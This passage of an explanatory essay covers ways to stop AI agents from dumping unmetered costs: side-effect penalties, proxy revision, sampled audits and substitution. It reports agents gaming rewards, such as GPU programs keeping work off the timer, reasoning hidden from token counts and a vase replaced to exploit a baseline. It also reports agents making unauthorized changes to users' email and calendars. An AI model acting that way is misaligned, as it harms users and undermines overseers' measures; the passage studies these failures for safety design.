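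Removing the budget altogether is also risky. Ye and Tan describe a research system in which two agents kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days, at a cost of $47,000. A cap at several times normal use would probably have stopped them early without putting pressure on ordinary runs. Such a cap wouldn't reduce ordinary waste, so it makes most sense where the metered resource is cheap and the work an agent might shift is expensive.

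Agents trained by Lamb and colleagues made fewer calls per step when they had more steps available, which is weak evidence that looser budgets reduce substitution.

### Penalties for side effects in general

A general side-effect penalty is meant to cover harms that nobody thought to list. After each action, it compares the state of the world, $s$, with a *baseline* state, $s'$, such as the one that would have followed if the agent had done nothing. It then subtracts $\beta\, d(s; s')$ from the reward, where $d$ measures the difference and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Krakovna and colleagues use a measure called *relative reachability*:

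$$d(s; s') = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|}\sum_{x \in \mathcal{S}} \max\big(R(s'; x) - R(s; x),\; 0\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of all states. $R(s; x)$ is 1 if the agent is already in state $x$, decreases with the number of steps it needs to get from $s$ to $x$, and is 0 if it can't get there. An action that makes many states permanently unreachable therefore receives a large penalty.

Krakovna and colleagues tested this in small grid worlds. In one, the shortest route to the goal pushed a box into a corner, and the agent could never get it out. The agent took that route when it had no penalty, but with the relative reachability penalty it took a slightly longer one that left the box movable.

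Other tests showed that the choice of baseline matters. In one, a conveyor belt carried sushi to a hungry person. When the baseline was the starting state, the agent took the sushi off the belt, because the person eating it would have been an irreversible change. In another, the agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it fell and broke. When the baseline was a world in which the agent had never acted, under some versions of the penalty the agent collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment avoided both problems.

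*Attainable utility preservation* measures how an action changes the agent's ability to pursue other goals. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, write the reward as:

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|$$

$Q_i(s,a)$ is how much of an extra reward $i$ the agent could still earn after taking action $a$, $\varnothing$ means doing nothing, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The agent does not have to pursue the extra rewards, which can be random. The idea is that breaking something makes many goals harder to reach, probably including the goal the designer failed to specify.

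*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) tested an earlier version in five grid worlds. With a perfect model of its world, the agent behaved as intended in all five, while an earlier form of relative reachability did so in three. A version without such a model succeeded in four. When the penalty was too strong, the agent never went to the goal.

The 2020 experiments used SafeLife, a much larger game in which an agent builds or removes patterns of cells and can destroy fragile green ones by accident. These are the results compared with an agent trained without a penalty:

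| Task | Reward | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns | Higher | 28% |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 111% | 39% |
| Build patterns among more green cells | Lower | 63% |
| Remove red cells | About the same | About 75% |

The penalty reduced side effects on every task, but by very different amounts. When Turner and colleagues made it too strong, the agent stopped moving.

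Neither method would reliably count an hour that a user loses to answering the agent's questions. Both measure what the agent can still do, and answering questions leaves the files, accounts and tools unchanged. A question may be a single step for the agent whether the user needs ten seconds or an hour to answer it. Attainable utility preservation also penalizes both gains and losses in what the agent can do, so it could penalize a useful answer that opened up new options more than a useless one.

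These methods would do better at preventing an agent from deleting a database, which makes many states unreachable. To cover the user's time, the agent's model of the world would have to include it, and some of the extra rewards would have to depend on it. A designer who had thought to include the time could put a price on it directly. Exact relative reachability is also impractical to compute outside grid worlds, because it compares every pair of states.

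### Revising the objective

A designer can also start with an incomplete budget and correct it as they find omissions. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this can work in their model. They keep the compactness condition from their result about unlimited losses, and assume that utility $U$ and the resource constraint $C$ are smooth, with $U$ concave and $C$ convex. Roughly, this means that each further increase in an attribute adds no more utility than the last and uses at least as many resources. The human sees the whole state of the world and, at regular intervals, can replace the robot's proxy or switch the robot off.

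Regular updates alone aren't enough. Before the next one, a robot could destroy a large amount of an ignored attribute for a tiny gain in a counted one, so in the worst case the human does best to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore add the assumption that the robot is *efficient*, meaning that it gives up ignored attributes only when this serves the counted ones. The human should then count the attributes with the highest *sensitivity*:

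$$\frac{\partial U/\partial s_i}{\partial C/\partial s_i}$$

This is how much utility a small increase in attribute $i$ adds per unit of resources used. If the proxy values these attributes as the human does, any change close to the current state that raises the proxy also raises the human's utility. The human can accumulate these gains if the robot changes the world slowly enough between updates.

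In the content recommendation example, revenue and engagement each start at 1, with a sensitivity of 1/2, while diversity and well-being each start at 7, with a sensitivity of 1/14. The designer is therefore right to count revenue and engagement at first. When all four attributes reach 5, each has a sensitivity of 1/10. A human who keeps checking would stop the system there, before utility starts to fall.

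By the same rule, the budget in the ten-check task should count the user's minutes, because a minute is worth 50 cents and a check only 2 cents.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider a robot that keeps every ignored attribute at its starting level. If its proxy values the counted attributes as the human would at those levels, every gain in the proxy is also a gain for the human. If the human also updates the proxy so that the robot always trades off the most and least sensitive attributes while keeping the rest fixed, the world converges to the best feasible state. They acknowledge that keeping a large, unknown set of attributes fixed is difficult in practice.

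The assumption of slow change may also fail in training. In the maths experiment by Gan and colleagues, hidden reasoning went from uncommon to nearly universal within 200 training steps, so a designer would have had to check often. A designer who sees only token counts also doesn't know what to revise.

### Auditing a sample of runs

An audit can find costs that are impractical to measure on every run. The auditor picks some finished runs at random, collects bills from outside providers, looks for leftover files and processes, and asks users and reviewers how much time they spent. Choosing the runs after they finish keeps the agent from behaving differently in the audited ones. Neu and Harrison similarly linked Medicare patients' hospital bills to their later bills for nursing homes and home care.

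A designer can also use audits in training. If the auditor checks a share $q$ of runs and finds an unmetered cost $U$ in one of them, the agent should lose $U/q$, so that its expected charge is the true cost:

$$q \cdot \frac{U}{q} = U$$

If the auditor checks one run in 20, a question that takes 50 cents' worth of the user's time costs the agent $10 in an audited run and nothing in the others. The average charge is still the correct 50 cents, but the occasional large penalties make the reward noisier, so training would probably need more runs.

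Audits also take staff time. If each takes ten minutes at $30 an hour, checking one run in 20 adds 25 cents per run, which is more than the whole ten-check task costs when the agent does it well. Checking fewer runs is cheaper but more likely to miss rare harms. If one run in a hundred places a heavy burden on someone, a sample of 100 runs has a 37 percent chance of including none of them.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) reports an audit of 2,211 runs in which 11 models did office tasks with email, calendars and support tickets. A program compared every change an agent made with a list of the changes the user had authorized. Agents made at least one unauthorized change in 15.2 percent of all runs and in 12.8 percent of the runs that achieved the user's goal. In those successful runs, it was mostly because agents acted on ambiguous requests instead of asking what the user meant, and the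 12.8 percent falls to 4.1 percent when the ambiguous tasks are excluded. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 both achieved the goal in about 88 percent of runs, but DeepSeek made unauthorized changes in 23.9 percent and GPT-5.4 in 7.5 percent.

The program counted only successful changes, so if an agent had asked twenty needless questions, none would have counted against it. An audit of full cost would also have to count the questions and, ideally, the time they took. Even then, auditors can miss costs that appear months later or fall on someone they don't think to ask.

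### Does the pressure just move to the next gap?

One objection to adding meters is that each one shifts costs to another unmetered resource. If the budget counts the user's minutes, the agent may use the time of the user's colleagues instead, and if it counts theirs too, someone else's. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem supports this objection, since every attribute omitted from the proxy falls to its lower bound, no matter how many others are included. The GPU programs in CUDA-L1 also had more than one way to keep work off the timer, so fixing one left the others available.

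But the theorem assumes that the robot can always trade a little of an ignored attribute for more of a counted one, and real substitutes often cost the agent something. Suppose the designer of the ten-check task charges for the user's minutes but not for a colleague's. Explaining each figure to the colleague takes 1,500 tokens, or 1.5 cents, and the colleague's extra mistakes lower the reward by another cent on average. Asking the colleague then costs 2.5 cents, compared with 2 cents for the agent's own check, so the agent does the check itself and the designer doesn't need to meter the colleague's time.

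This protection depends on how strong the pressure is. If the designer triples the token price, the agent's own check costs 6 cents and asking the colleague costs 5.5, so the agent shifts the work to the colleague after all. A tight cap on tokens could have the same effect.

Covering the easiest substitute did work in the maths experiment by Gan and colleagues. Total token use fell along with hidden reasoning, so the reasoning hadn't simply moved elsewhere in the text.

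Some substitutes are more dangerous than the cheapest ones because they put no limit on the possible loss. If an agent can reach one, such as an uncapped cloud account, the designer should cap it or remove the agent's access, even if the agent seems unlikely to use it.
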